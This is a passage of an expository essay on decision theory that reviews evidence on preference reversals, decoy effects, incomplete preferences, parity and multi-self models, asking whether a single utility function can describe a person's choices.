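Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, also psychologists, found a case in 1971 that is harder to fit into one utility function. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* gives a pair of bets of the kind they used. One is a 28 in 36 chance of $10 and the other a 3 in 36 chance of $100, so their average winnings are similar, at about $7.80 and $8.30. Most people choose the safer bet, but when asked to price each bet, most put a higher price on the long shot.

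Suppose Ana chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but the lowest price she would accept is $7 for the safer bet and $12 for the long shot. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she is indifferent between the long shot and $12, prefers $12 to $7, and is indifferent between $7 and the safer bet. By transitivity, she prefers the long shot, but she chose the safer bet.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own version, hoping to show that the result didn't apply to economics, but found the same reversals between choice and price even with real money at stake. According to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making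 Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes in Attention to Different Attributes*, more than half of responses can reverse when researchers design the bets to produce reversals.

A reference-dependent function can explain part of this. Someone who names a selling price already owns the bet, so she measures gains and losses from owning it, and giving up a chance of winning $100 may feel like a large loss. But Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals, though fewer, when they asked what people would pay to buy a bet, and a buyer doesn't own the bet yet. To cover both cases, the function needs the question as an input, which means it is hardly one ranking of bets.

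*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers a different explanation, that people find some comparisons hard. A standard way to get a price for a bet is to show a person a list of sums and ask, for each one, whether she would rather have the sum or the bet. If the comparison is hard, her answers drift toward the middle of the list. If each list runs from zero to the bet's prize, the middle is $50 for the long shot, far above its average winnings, and $5 for the safer bet, below its average winnings. So the long shot ends up overpriced, and Ana may have had stable preferences that the price list measured badly.

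Similar reversals occur in choices over time. *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, published in December 2024, compares a smaller sum of money soon with a larger sum later. Participants chose the smaller, sooner sum 74 per cent of the time, but bid more for it than for the larger sum only 31 per cent of the time. An estimate of their patience would therefore depend heavily on whether they were asked to choose or to bid.

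### The attraction effect

*Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which Tversky and the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson offered one group a choice between $6 and a nice pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Almost nobody wanted it, but the nice pen's share rose to 46 per cent. Researchers call this the attraction effect. More people choose an option (the target) when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the other option (the competitor).

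Differences in taste can't explain the rise. If each person has a fixed ranking, anyone who picks the nice pen from the three options would still pick it without the plain pen there, however much rankings vary between people. So adding the plain pen could lower the nice pen's share but never raise it. Theorists call this condition regularity. It is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* credits a 1982 study by Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto with first showing that people violate it.

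The effect became a common example in textbooks and popular books. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) noted that nearly all demonstrations of it described every option with numbers, such as a quality rating and a price. They knew of only five studies, including two by Simonson and Tversky, that had found the effect with more realistic options, and they could not replicate any of the five.

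Across 38 of their own studies, the researchers varied how people learned about the options. In one, 507 people chose between a 73 per cent chance of $197 and a 28 per cent chance of $516. The decoy was a 23 per cent chance of $507. When the chances were shown as numbers, adding the decoy doubled the share choosing the $516 gamble, from 14 to 28 per cent. When they were drawn as shaded parts of a wheel, the share went from 24 to 26 per cent, which could easily be noise. In another study, with 791 people, the share went from 21 to 37 per cent with numbers and from 34 to 35 per cent with wheels.

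In 19 other studies, people chose among options such as drinks, popcorn and hotel rooms in photographs, and the target's share fell in 14. For example, adding a diluted grape drink cut the share choosing ordinary grape from 53 to 39 per cent. Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five purely numerical comparisons, in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or descriptions, and in none of the 27 where people could experience or see at least one of the attributes. Some of these samples were small enough to miss a modest effect, but sample size is unlikely to explain all 27 null results. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, also found no effect when people chose films by their titles.

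More recent results are mixed. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, had a journal accept their plan before they collected the data. They found the effect in choices between flats, whether the flats were described with numbers or bar graphs, but its strength depended on the type of display and the order of the options. Ibarra and Suri (2025), in *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, tried to replicate a perceptual decoy effect from a study of monkeys and found that the decoys did not reliably bias choice.

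Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred it from the wines each shop sold on the same day. They compared 20 pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated. A wine did about one percentage point better against its partner when it beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating. This is weaker evidence than a good experiment, because wines weren't assigned to shops at random and the comparison was with an average rather than a wine shoppers could buy. But if the effect is real, it is far smaller than the one with the pens.

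It also matters what we count as an effect. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably raised the target's share relative to the competitor's but only weakly raised its share of all choices. Only a rise in the share of all choices violates regularity. Frederick and colleagues' online study of televisions, with about 4,000 respondents, illustrates the difference. When the quality ratings were numbers, the decoy left the target at 28 per cent of choices, down from 29, while the competitor fell from 71 to 56. So the target gained on the competitor without gaining any buyers. (After the researchers corrected for people clicking at random, the target did gain.)

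Individuals may also differ a lot from the average. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the target 52 per cent of the time on average, where 50 would mean no effect. Individual rates ranged from 38 to 68 per cent. Only seven people differed clearly from 50, and two of them chose the target less than half the time.

A reference-dependent function can explain the numerical version if the decoy becomes the reference point. Suppose flat A scores 3 for size and 1 for location, flat B scores 1 and 3, the decoy scores 2.5 and 0.5, and losses count double. Compared with the decoy, A gains 0.5 on each attribute, for a total of 1. B gains 2.5 on location but loses 1.5 on size, which counts as 3, so its total is −0.5. But this function has trouble explaining why the effect vanished when the chances were shown on wheels. People in a follow-up study judged those chances accurately, so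 the wheels gave them the same prizes, the same decoy and nearly the same chances as the numerical version.

Some of the attraction effect may be reasonable, as the diner's choice was. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, from December 2025, found that the effect is stronger when the feature the experimenter manipulates is a better predictor of the outcome people want. If decoys tend to appear alongside good options, a person who leans toward the target is using information from the menu.

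### Attention that adds up to a choice

Decision field theory gives a mechanism for effects like this. The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed it in 1993, and with Robert Roe they extended it to three or more options in 2001. In the theory, a person attends to one attribute at a time and switches between them at random. While Ana thinks about size, each flat gets credit for its size minus the average size of the other flats. While she thinks about location, each flat gets credit for location in the same way. The credits add up, and she chooses the first flat whose total reaches a threshold. The threshold is lower if she is in a hurry.

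The totals fade a little at each step, and similar options also suppress each other. In symbols,

P(t + 1) = S P(t) + V(t + 1),

where P is the list of totals, V is the list of new credits, and the matrix S contains the fading and the suppression.

Suppose Ana divides her attention evenly between size and location when she compares the same three flats. On average, A and B each score 2 and the decoy scores 1.5. Subtracting the average of the other two flats from each flat's score gives A and B a credit of 0.25 each and the decoy −0.5, so A and B are level after one step.

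Now suppose each total keeps 90 per cent of its value, and A and the decoy, which are similar, each subtract 10 per cent of the other's total. B is too different from both to interact with them. At the second step B has 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.475. A has 0.525, because subtracting 10 per cent of the decoy's −0.5 adds 0.05. A's lead over B then grows for a while. The model implies that the attraction effect should be stronger when people take longer to decide, which experimenters can test.

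In this model, the flats' scores and the average weight on each attribute never change. So a person could have quite stable values and still violate regularity because of how she compares things. Whether she also has "many objectives" depends on whether we count size and location as separate objectives or as parts of one.

Hasan and colleagues describe a rival model that can produce the same effect without this kind of suppression. In it, people give more weight to comparisons between similar options, so A's easy win over the decoy counts for more. They also point out that current models take the attribute scores as given, so they can't predict that a bar graph would work differently from a number. This is a problem for the models because the display seems to matter most in Frederick and colleagues' experiments.

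### Measuring one person's attitude to risk

If Ana has one utility function for money, researchers should be able to estimate it with one task and use it to predict what she does in another. In 2017 Andreas Pedroni and colleagues tried this with 1,507 people and six common tasks. In one task, participants earn money each time they pump up a balloon on a screen, but lose it all if the balloon bursts.

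How cautious people appeared varied from task to task, and so did their ranking from most to least cautious. When the researchers fitted prospect theory to the choices, a person's parameters also differed between tasks, so making the function reference-dependent didn't remove the inconsistency. The inconsistency seemed to arise partly because people used different strategies in different tasks.

Renato Frey and colleagues gave the same people 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires. According to *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*, a general factor accounted for half of the variance, and factors specific to particular domains accounted for the rest. What people did in tasks also differed greatly from what they reported about themselves. So people do seem to have something like a general taste for risk, but their behaviour in any one task is a poor guide to it.

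Noise may partly explain why the tasks agree weakly with each other. If repeating a task gives scores that correlate at 0.5 with the first attempt, two such tasks would correlate at about 0.5 even if both measured the same trait. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures*, a 2025 study of 358 measures, found that behavioural tasks were much less stable over time than self-reports. The weak agreement is therefore good evidence against inferring someone's utility function from a single task, but weaker evidence that she has a different function for each task.

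### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Many of these experiments use problems designed to make utility theory fail, so they don't show how often it fails. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier set. According to *SimBench* (2025), 14,711 American online workers took part. A typical problem is a choice between a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of winning $26 and a 5 per cent chance of losing $1, and a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of winning $21 and a 5 per cent chance of winning $23. Participants received a tenth of the winnings from one of their choices.

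Peterson and colleagues used a neural network, a very flexible kind of statistical model, to find the best utility function rather than picking one to test. In the expected utility version, the network could adjust only the utility of each sum of money. In the prospect theory version, it could also replace each probability with a weight. In the context-dependent version, it took in both gambles at once and could combine their numbers in any way, so the value of one gamble could depend on the other. The researchers trained each version on about 9,000 problems and tested it on the rest.

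| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent | 84.81% |

Allowing for context improves predictions by about 34 problems in a thousand compared with expected utility. Despite the reversals and decoys, a single utility function still achieves most of the accuracy of a model that includes context. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 established theories, including several in which the value of one gamble depends on the other, and none did better than prospect theory.

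The "mixture of theories" model comes closest to the idea that context selects among several objectives. It has two ways of weighting probabilities and two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. For each pair of gambles, a network determines how to blend these parts, based mostly on the largest and smallest possible payoffs and how much the payoffs vary. Despite having so few parts, the mixture does nearly as well as the unrestricted network.

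Part of the improvement has little to do with what people want. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the mixture uses a fixed chance that people will pick the worse one, regardless of the utilities. Any ordinary utility function already ranks such a pair correctly, but the expected utility model makes errors more likely when two gambles have similar values, which was apparently the wrong way to model mistakes in these easy cases.

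The table also pools many people, and pooled choices can be inconsistent even when each person's choices are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three gambles A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A, which is a cycle. Peterson and colleagues therefore also adjusted the mixture to individual participants, and it still predicted slightly better than the best standard form of prospect theory, with an average squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

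*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a program that searched for formulas to fit 8,931 of the same problems. It rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, but its most accurate formula compared the gambles with each other and gave more weight to the advantages of each. Seror's *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) tested a list of simple rules, such as avoiding regret or focusing on the most likely payoff, on three other sets of lottery choices. For most people, a few of these rules covered more of their choices than expected if they followed a standard utility model.

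### Reason-based choice

The mixture of theories doesn't specify what a person cares about when she switches from one utility function to the other. Dietrich and List (2016) model this in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. In their model, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which matter to her in a given context. The theory attributes to her a fixed ranking of bundles of properties and a salience function M, which takes a context K and gives the set of properties M(K) that matter there. She ignores every property outside M(K) and picks the option whose remaining bundle ranks highest.

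Their main example is a fruit basket at a dinner party. Pauline likes big fruit, but she cares more about not taking the last fruit of its kind. William has the same preferences, but the smell of chocolate stops him noticing whether a choice is polite. The basket has two small apples and one big banana. Both guests see each apple as "small and polite" and the banana as just "big", so both take an apple. Then someone adds a small pear covered in chocolate. Pauline still takes an apple. William now notices only size, so he takes the banana.

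Pauline, like Ana with the cake, always cares about the same properties, but one of them, politeness, depends on what else is in the basket. With William, the context changes which properties he cares about. Dietrich and List suggest that norm-following often works like Pauline's case and framing effects like William's.

William's choices can be described with one objective or with two, as Dietrich and List note, and the same was true of Ana's clothes. The theory rules out some choices because the modeller has to list the possible properties in advance, and the same properties must matter in any two contexts that have the same general features. For example, we can't say that William forgot his manners on Tuesday unless something about Tuesday's basket was different. But if the list includes properties as specific as "this apple in this basket", the theory fits every possible record of choices,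 which is the same problem we had when we tagged desserts with their menus.

If the list of properties is sensible, the theory can predict choices from baskets nobody has seen before. Suppose we know that William cares about size and politeness, and that he stops caring about politeness when chocolate is present. We can then predict which mango he will take, which we couldn't do from a ranking of apples and bananas. The prediction could still fail if mangoes make some new property matter to him.

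We often can't tell from the theory which explanation of a choice is right. A person who shows the attraction effect when choosing a flat may always care about how many options a flat beats, or each new flat may draw her attention to a new comparison. Dietrich and List construct both versions, and both lead to the same choices. They suggest using other evidence, such as what people report about their reasons.

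The philosopher Schwarz asks what it means for a property to be the one that matters. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. The theory that you care only about the colour of the cup predicts your choice as well as the theory that you care about the taste. In this case we could swap the cups, and if you still took the coffee, the colour wasn't your reason.

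## Many values in one person

Swapping the cups works when only one property matters to the person choosing, but usually several do. When Ana compares two jobs, she cares about the salary, the hours, the people she would work with, and whether the work does anyone any good. A single utility function can include many values like these. It may not be able to describe her if there is no rate at which she would trade some of them for others, or if she applies one ranking to some choices and a different ranking to others. People who find it obvious that one number can't capture all this may therefore have quite different claims in mind.

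### Values with a rate of exchange

Suppose one more free evening a week is worth £3,000 a year to Ana. If salary and evenings are all she cares about, her utility for a job is

u = salary in thousands + 3 × free evenings per week.

A job at £40,000 with four free evenings scores 52, and a job at £46,000 with one free evening scores 49, so she takes the first. We could add the commute, the colleagues and the canteen, each with its own weight, and every job would still get a single score. One utility function can therefore include a hundred values, as long as there are rates of exchange between them.

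The rates don't have to be constant either. Ana's fifth free evening is probably worth less to her than her first, and we can represent that by replacing the 3 with a curve. But the curve can't change. If an extra evening in a given job is worth £3,000 to her on Monday, it should be worth £3,000 on Tuesday. A rate that changed while everything she cares about stayed the same would be evidence against the single function.

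In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Bruce Edmonds considers whether one utility function can describe how people play chess. Early in a game, players can't calculate through to a win, so they judge positions by rough indicators, such as the number of pieces, the control of central squares and the time left on the clock. Edmonds observes that players weigh these indicators differently depending on the position and the opponent, and may do so even when the same opponents reach the same position in another game. He concludes that no single utility function usefully describes the play.

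A single function can account for most of that variation. Someone who only wants to win should care more about central squares in some positions than in others, and chess programs that rate every position with one number also give those squares different weights in different positions. The example of the same position against the same opponent is better evidence against a single function, though the player may have learned something between the two games or may be erratic.

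Edmonds also doubts that money is a common measure for everything else. Firms sometimes swap research information they could have sold, and nobody could predict who will marry whom by adding up the financial consequences, though these are large. A price does show that somebody accepted a trade at that rate. If Ana's choice of job implies that an evening is worth £3,000 a year, it is useful to ask whether she also turns down evening work that pays less.

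### Small improvements

The best-known argument that some values have no rate of exchange is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits it to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa and illustrates it with a career in corporate law and a career in philosophy, described in enough detail that neither seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the law career better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophy career. If the original two had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, so neither is better and they aren't equally good.

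No utility function can reproduce this pattern. If law and philosophy get the same number, and law with the raise gets a higher number than law, then law with the raise also gets a higher number than philosophy.

Chang answers the objection that one career may really be better and we just can't tell which by turning to a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. You taste a pungent coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Since the question is only how the drinks taste to you, you seem to have nothing left to find out. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of the coffee is fading by the time you taste the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang suggests comparing two dresses instead, because you can see both at once.

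Appealing to ignorance doesn't do much to defend the claim that Ana has a utility function. Suppose one career is better for her and she doesn't know which. If she maximises expected utility, she averages over the possibilities and gets one number for each career. Either the numbers are equal, and a raise of £1,000 would make her prefer law, or they differ, and she already has a preference. Her uncertainty therefore doesn't explain why the raise leaves her undecided. A defender could say that she has a slight preference for philosophy that she hasn't noticed, and that the raise was too small to overcome it. That is possible, but the defender then has to suppose that she is wrong about her preferences every time this happens.

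Chang has another version of the argument that doesn't rely on judging a particular pair of careers. It starts with a law career so well paid that it is clearly better than the philosophy career, and cuts the salary a dollar at a time until the law career is clearly worse. One dollar can't turn a better career into a worse one, so at some salary on the way down the law career is neither better nor worse. If it were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse. But those two salaries are only a dollar apart, and we assumed that a dollar can't make that difference, so the two careers aren't equally good either.

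This argument looks suspiciously like the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so he is still not bald after losing all of them. John Broome thinks that in hard cases it is indeterminate which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald. Chang denies that the argument depends on vagueness.

### Parity

Most philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument conclude that the two options can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that we have overlooked a fourth way they can compare besides better, worse and equally good. She calls it being "on a par".

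Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither was more creative and that they weren't equally creative. Now imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, who is terrible. Each sculptor is slightly worse than the last in one respect and otherwise the same. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so we can compare them. Chang claims that such a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So if we work back up the line one sculptor at a time, we can still compare Mozart with each of them, including Michelangelo.

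The objection about baldness also applies to the steps here. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) claims that the argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl also reject the starting point. In *The case for comparability*, they argue that every comparative in ordinary language obeys a general rule. Applied to "good", it implies that of any two things that can be good at all, one is at least as good as the other. They think we need this rule to explain why several common patterns of inference seem valid. The rule would exclude both parity and incomparability.

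The dispute matters a great deal for the theory of value but less for utility functions. If law and philosophy are on a par, or incomparable, a preference ordering that tracks their value is incomplete. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better", Ana's preferences could still have gaps, because a person's attitudes don't automatically match the facts about what is better.

### A set of utility functions

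Incomplete preferences can still be orderly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person might not always be able to say which of two options she prefers. They thought a theory that allowed for this would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", and they left it for later.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out such a theory. In place of one utility function, a person has a set of them, *U*. She finds lottery *p* at least as good as lottery *q* if and only if

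the expected utility of *p* is at least that of *q* for every *u* in *U*.

If the utility functions disagree about two options, she has no ranking between them. Dubra and colleagues proved that some set of utility functions represents a person's preferences in this way whenever those preferences are transitive and satisfy the independence axiom and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom. The proof covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones.

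For example, suppose two functions represent Ana's preferences about jobs. One gives a lot of weight to money and the other to free time.

| | u₁ (mostly money) | u₂ (mostly time) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 2 |
| Law with a raise | 7 | 2.5 |
| Teaching | 3 | 8 |
| Civil service | 4 | 4 |

Both functions rank law with a raise above law alone. They rank law and teaching differently, with or without the raise. So Ana's preferences fit the pattern in the small-improvement argument without contradiction.

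The two functions also lead to some definite predictions. Ana has no ranking between law and the civil service, or between teaching and the civil service. But a coin toss between law and teaching has an expected utility of 4.5 on u₁ and 5 on u₂, while the civil service has a utility of only 4 on each, so she should prefer the coin toss.

The number of functions in the set is not the number of values Ana has. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ leaves the set's rankings the same, because whenever the two functions rank a pair of options the same way, so does their average. Each function is also a complete way of trading money against time, not a single value. The set doesn't settle the dispute about parity either, since it leaves law and teaching unranked whether or not they are on a par. Chang goes further in *Parity, interval value, and choice* and proves that a related device, which gives each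 option a range of values instead of a number, is incompatible with parity.

Forty years earlier, the economist Robert Aumann had kept a single function but weakened the requirement on it. In Aumann (1962), *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the function must give one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the person prefers it, but the reverse doesn't have to hold. The plain average of u₁ and u₂ is one such function. It gives law 4, law with a raise 4.75 and teaching 5.5, so it ranks the raise as an improvement, as Ana does, but it also puts teaching above both law jobs. If we count u₁ three times as heavily as u₂, law gets 5 and teaching 4.25, so law ranks above teaching. Both averages respect all of Ana's preferences, but we can't tell from either one that there is a gap in her preferences. An early version of the paper by Dubra and colleagues, which appeared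 under a pseudonym as Manolo (2002), *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, calls this loss of information a major disadvantage of Aumann's approach.

### But people choose anyway

If Ana eventually takes the teaching job, an economist who infers preferences from choices will conclude that she likes teaching at least as much as law. This method doesn't allow for the possibility that she has no ranking of the two.

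Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, shows how inferring preferences from choices can go wrong. In Goodman's example, Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, and we know she likes pie better with whipped cream. If her first choice means that pie is at least as good as sorbet, we can predict that she will always take pie with cream over sorbet. If pie and sorbet are on a par, we can't predict this, because pie with cream may also be on a par with sorbet. Goodman applies this to AI systems meant to learn what people want by watching them choose. Such a system would attribute to Alice a ranking of the desserts that she doesn't have.

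A person whose preferences have gaps can still choose sensibly. Amartya Sen's advice is to choose any option that no other available option beats. Ana may choose either option when deciding between law and teaching, or between law with a raise and teaching. If all three are available, she may choose teaching or law with a raise, but not plain law, because law with a raise is better.

We might try to describe this as indifference. Stewart (2020) points out in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* that we can always turn the gaps into ties and get a complete relation that permits the same choices. However, the ties aren't transitive. Ana would be indifferent between law and teaching, and between teaching and law with a raise, but she would prefer law with a raise to law without one. No utility function can represent those preferences. An observer could detect this if Ana reported every option she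 was willing to take. Offered law and teaching, she would name both. If she were using a single ranking, adding law with a raise would rule out both or neither, but it rules out only law.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which someone whose values conflict may choose an option only if it is best on at least one weighting of her values that she hasn't ruled out. When Ana chooses between law, teaching and the civil service, Sen's rule permits the civil service because neither of the other jobs beats it on both functions. Levi's rule excludes it because, however she weights u₁ against u₂, law or teaching scores above the civil service's 4. Levi's answer seems better here, since by choosing the civil service Ana would pass up a coin toss between law and teaching that she prefers. His rule also means that we can't work out her permitted choices by comparing jobs in pairs,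 because she may choose the civil service when law or teaching is the only alternative.

If Ana takes exactly one option each time, the gaps in her preferences may not show, or they may look like a cycle. She could choose law over teaching one day, teaching over law with a raise the next, and law with a raise over law the day after, and each choice would be permissible. Whether someone could exploit her by offering trades in that order is a separate question, discussed below.

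### Letting people say they can't decide

Most experiments force people to choose, but Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let them leave some options unranked. They used people's answers about monetary gambles to estimate their preferences, and paid them according to the estimates rather than the individual choices. About 39 per cent of subjects expressed incomplete preferences, though they did so infrequently. When Nielsen and Rigotti made people choose, they saw more inconsistencies and reversals. So some of the reversals in experiments on context might come from forcing people to rank options they hadn't ranked.

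*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which some subjects could put off the decision. Most of those who did so departed from utility maximisation mainly because they sometimes hesitated, and the choices they did make were fairly consistent. When these people fell short of full rationality, transitive but incomplete preferences usually fitted them better than a complete ranking did. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment without risk in which people could select several options from a menu. Stable preferences, allowing for ties between options or gaps in the ranking, explained nearly 60 per cent of the subjects well. Many subjects had real ties, which is a reason not to read every hesitation as a gap.

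Gaps in a person's preferences can also come from beliefs. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the subjects chose as if they had several estimates of a probability and preferred one bet to another only when it was better under every estimate. Such a person may know exactly what she values but be unsure how likely she is to get it.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that completeness fails for a substantial minority of people, at least some of the time. The failure is modest, because a person with a few gaps in her preferences still ranks most options, and a single utility function will predict most of her choices.

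### A different ranking for different menus

Incomplete preferences are stable preferences with holes in them. A more radical idea is that Ana has several complete rankings and switches between them. Kalai and colleagues define this exactly. A list of orderings, or rationales, accounts for a person's choices if, for every menu, the option she picks is at the top of at least one ordering on the list. (The diner who changes his order when he hears about the frog's legs needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.)

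Two of their examples show that having two motives isn't the same as needing two orderings. Suppose Ana's brother is moving house, and she can help all weekend, help for an afternoon, or stay in bed. She wants to do the most decent thing available unless it would ruin her weekend, in which case she does what she likes best. Helping all weekend is the most decent of the three options, but it would ruin her weekend, so she stays in bed. If her brother needs only an afternoon's help, the most decent option wouldn't ruin her weekend, so she goes. Her choice between the afternoon and bed therefore depends on whether she could also help all weekend, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

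With a slight change to the condition, a single ranking covers all of Ana's choices, though she has the same two motives. She now chooses the most decent option that does enough good, and if no option does enough good, she chooses the most comfortable one. Her ranking puts the options that do enough good first, in order of decency, and all the others below them, in order of comfort.

The difficulty remains that N − 1 orderings can account for any choices among N options. The proof starts with any option *b* that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, there is an ordering with that option first and *b* second. If she chooses something other than *b*, the ordering with that option first explains it. If she chooses *b*, some option *x* must be missing from the menu, because she doesn't choose *b* from the full one. The ordering that starts with *x*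 has *b* next, so *b* is the best option available.

So with three desserts, two orderings can fit any record of choices that a single ordering can't. With four desserts, three orderings are enough for anyone's choices, even those of someone who picks at random.

Kalai and colleagues proved that the share of records that need fewer than N − 1 orderings goes to zero as N grows. With 20 options, their formula already puts that share below two in a thousand. If N − 2 orderings were enough for some record, we could arrange for each ordering to have a different option at the top, which would leave at least two options, *a* and *b*, at the top of none. The person could then never pick *a* from a menu that contains *a*, *b* and the top option of every ordering that puts *a* above *b*. Each of those orderings ranks its top option above *a*, and the others rank *b* above *a*. There are a great many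 such menus, and a random record is very unlikely to avoid *a* on every one of them.

This result means that saying a person has "several" rankings predicts nothing, because everybody has several. But it is remarkable if somebody's choices among 20 options fit just two rankings, because hardly any random record would.

### The second-cheapest wine

Even a small number of orderings can be misleading. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine on the list. Four wines at different prices can make eleven menus with at least two wines, and two orderings are enough to explain what such a person would choose from each menu.

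| Ordering, best first | Menus whose choice it explains |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,3,4} |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |

For example, when the choice is between wines 1 and 4, the second-cheapest is 4, which the second ordering ranks above 1. The explanation fits the choices perfectly, but it is absurd because nobody in a restaurant switches between these two rankings. People who choose the second-cheapest wine probably think the cheapest is undrinkable, or they don't want to look stingy.

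The number of orderings needed for N wines is the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded up, so a list of 60 wines needs six. But a longer wine list doesn't give the person four more objectives. Kalai and colleagues admit that their method, which uses only the person's choices, produces an explanation here that is far from the intuitive one.

Counting orderings works even less well for a voter who always picks the median candidate on a line from left to right. With 100 candidates and an odd number on each ballot, explaining her choices takes at least 41 orderings and perhaps as many as 91, close to the 99 that suffice for anybody, even though her behaviour is very orderly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that she may have just two opposed rankings and balance them in every choice. The number of orderings is therefore a poor count of a person's motives, because their definition lets only one ordering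 determine each choice.

### How many selves?

In many other models, all of a person's motives contribute to each choice. Economists often call these motives "selves", give each its own utility function, and combine the functions using a rule that can depend on the menu. In *Reason-based choice*, for instance, de Clippel and Eliaz treat the attraction effect as the outcome of bargaining between selves.

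Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, proved that such models usually have no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited, even if the researcher specifies completely how the selves' preferences combine. They measure how irrational a record of choices is by counting its violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and show that the number of selves needed to guarantee a fit rises in proportion to that count. The working paper, Ambrus and Rozen (2008), *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that for a class of combination rules that aren't affected by rescaling the utilities, at most five selves ("reasons") are enough for each violation ("mistake") in nearly all cases.

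The complaint that a single utility function can fit any set of choices also applies to explanations that use many selves. To avoid it, someone who explains Ana's choices this way has to say how many selves she has, or when each one takes over, before looking at the choices.

Some pluralist models do rule out some behaviour, so they can be tested. In Stewart's model, a person is willing to choose any option that is unbeaten on at least one of her rankings, and the same rankings apply to every menu. An option that is unbeaten on one ranking stays unbeaten when we remove other options, so she must still be willing to choose it. The rule-follower with the wine list violates this condition, and so does anyone who shows a real attraction effect. *Rationalization*, by Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, offers another testable model, in which a person picks her favourite among the options that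 she can justify to herself.

### Moving between rankings

If a person switches between rankings, her choices over several weeks could look like a cycle even if each ranking is transitive. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober asked whether such switching might explain the cycles that psychologists had reported.

In the opening example, a student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Jim starts to doubt her rationality, but she always picks the place nearest to where she has just been teaching, which is a different building each day. Her rankings on Monday, Wednesday and Friday differ, but each is consistent,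 and the cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices from all three days.

Switching between rankings can't produce every pattern, though. Another student's adviser picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C only 70 per cent of the time. If that adviser always had some transitive ranking, B would beat A on at most 10 per cent of occasions, and C would beat B on at most 10 per cent. On the remaining 80 per cent or more, A would beat B and B would beat C, so A would have to beat C. In general, writing P(x, y) for how often a person picks *x* over *y*,

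P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

Jim's adviser scores ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1 and just passes. The other adviser scores 1.1 and fails, although looking only at which place won most often would not reveal a problem.

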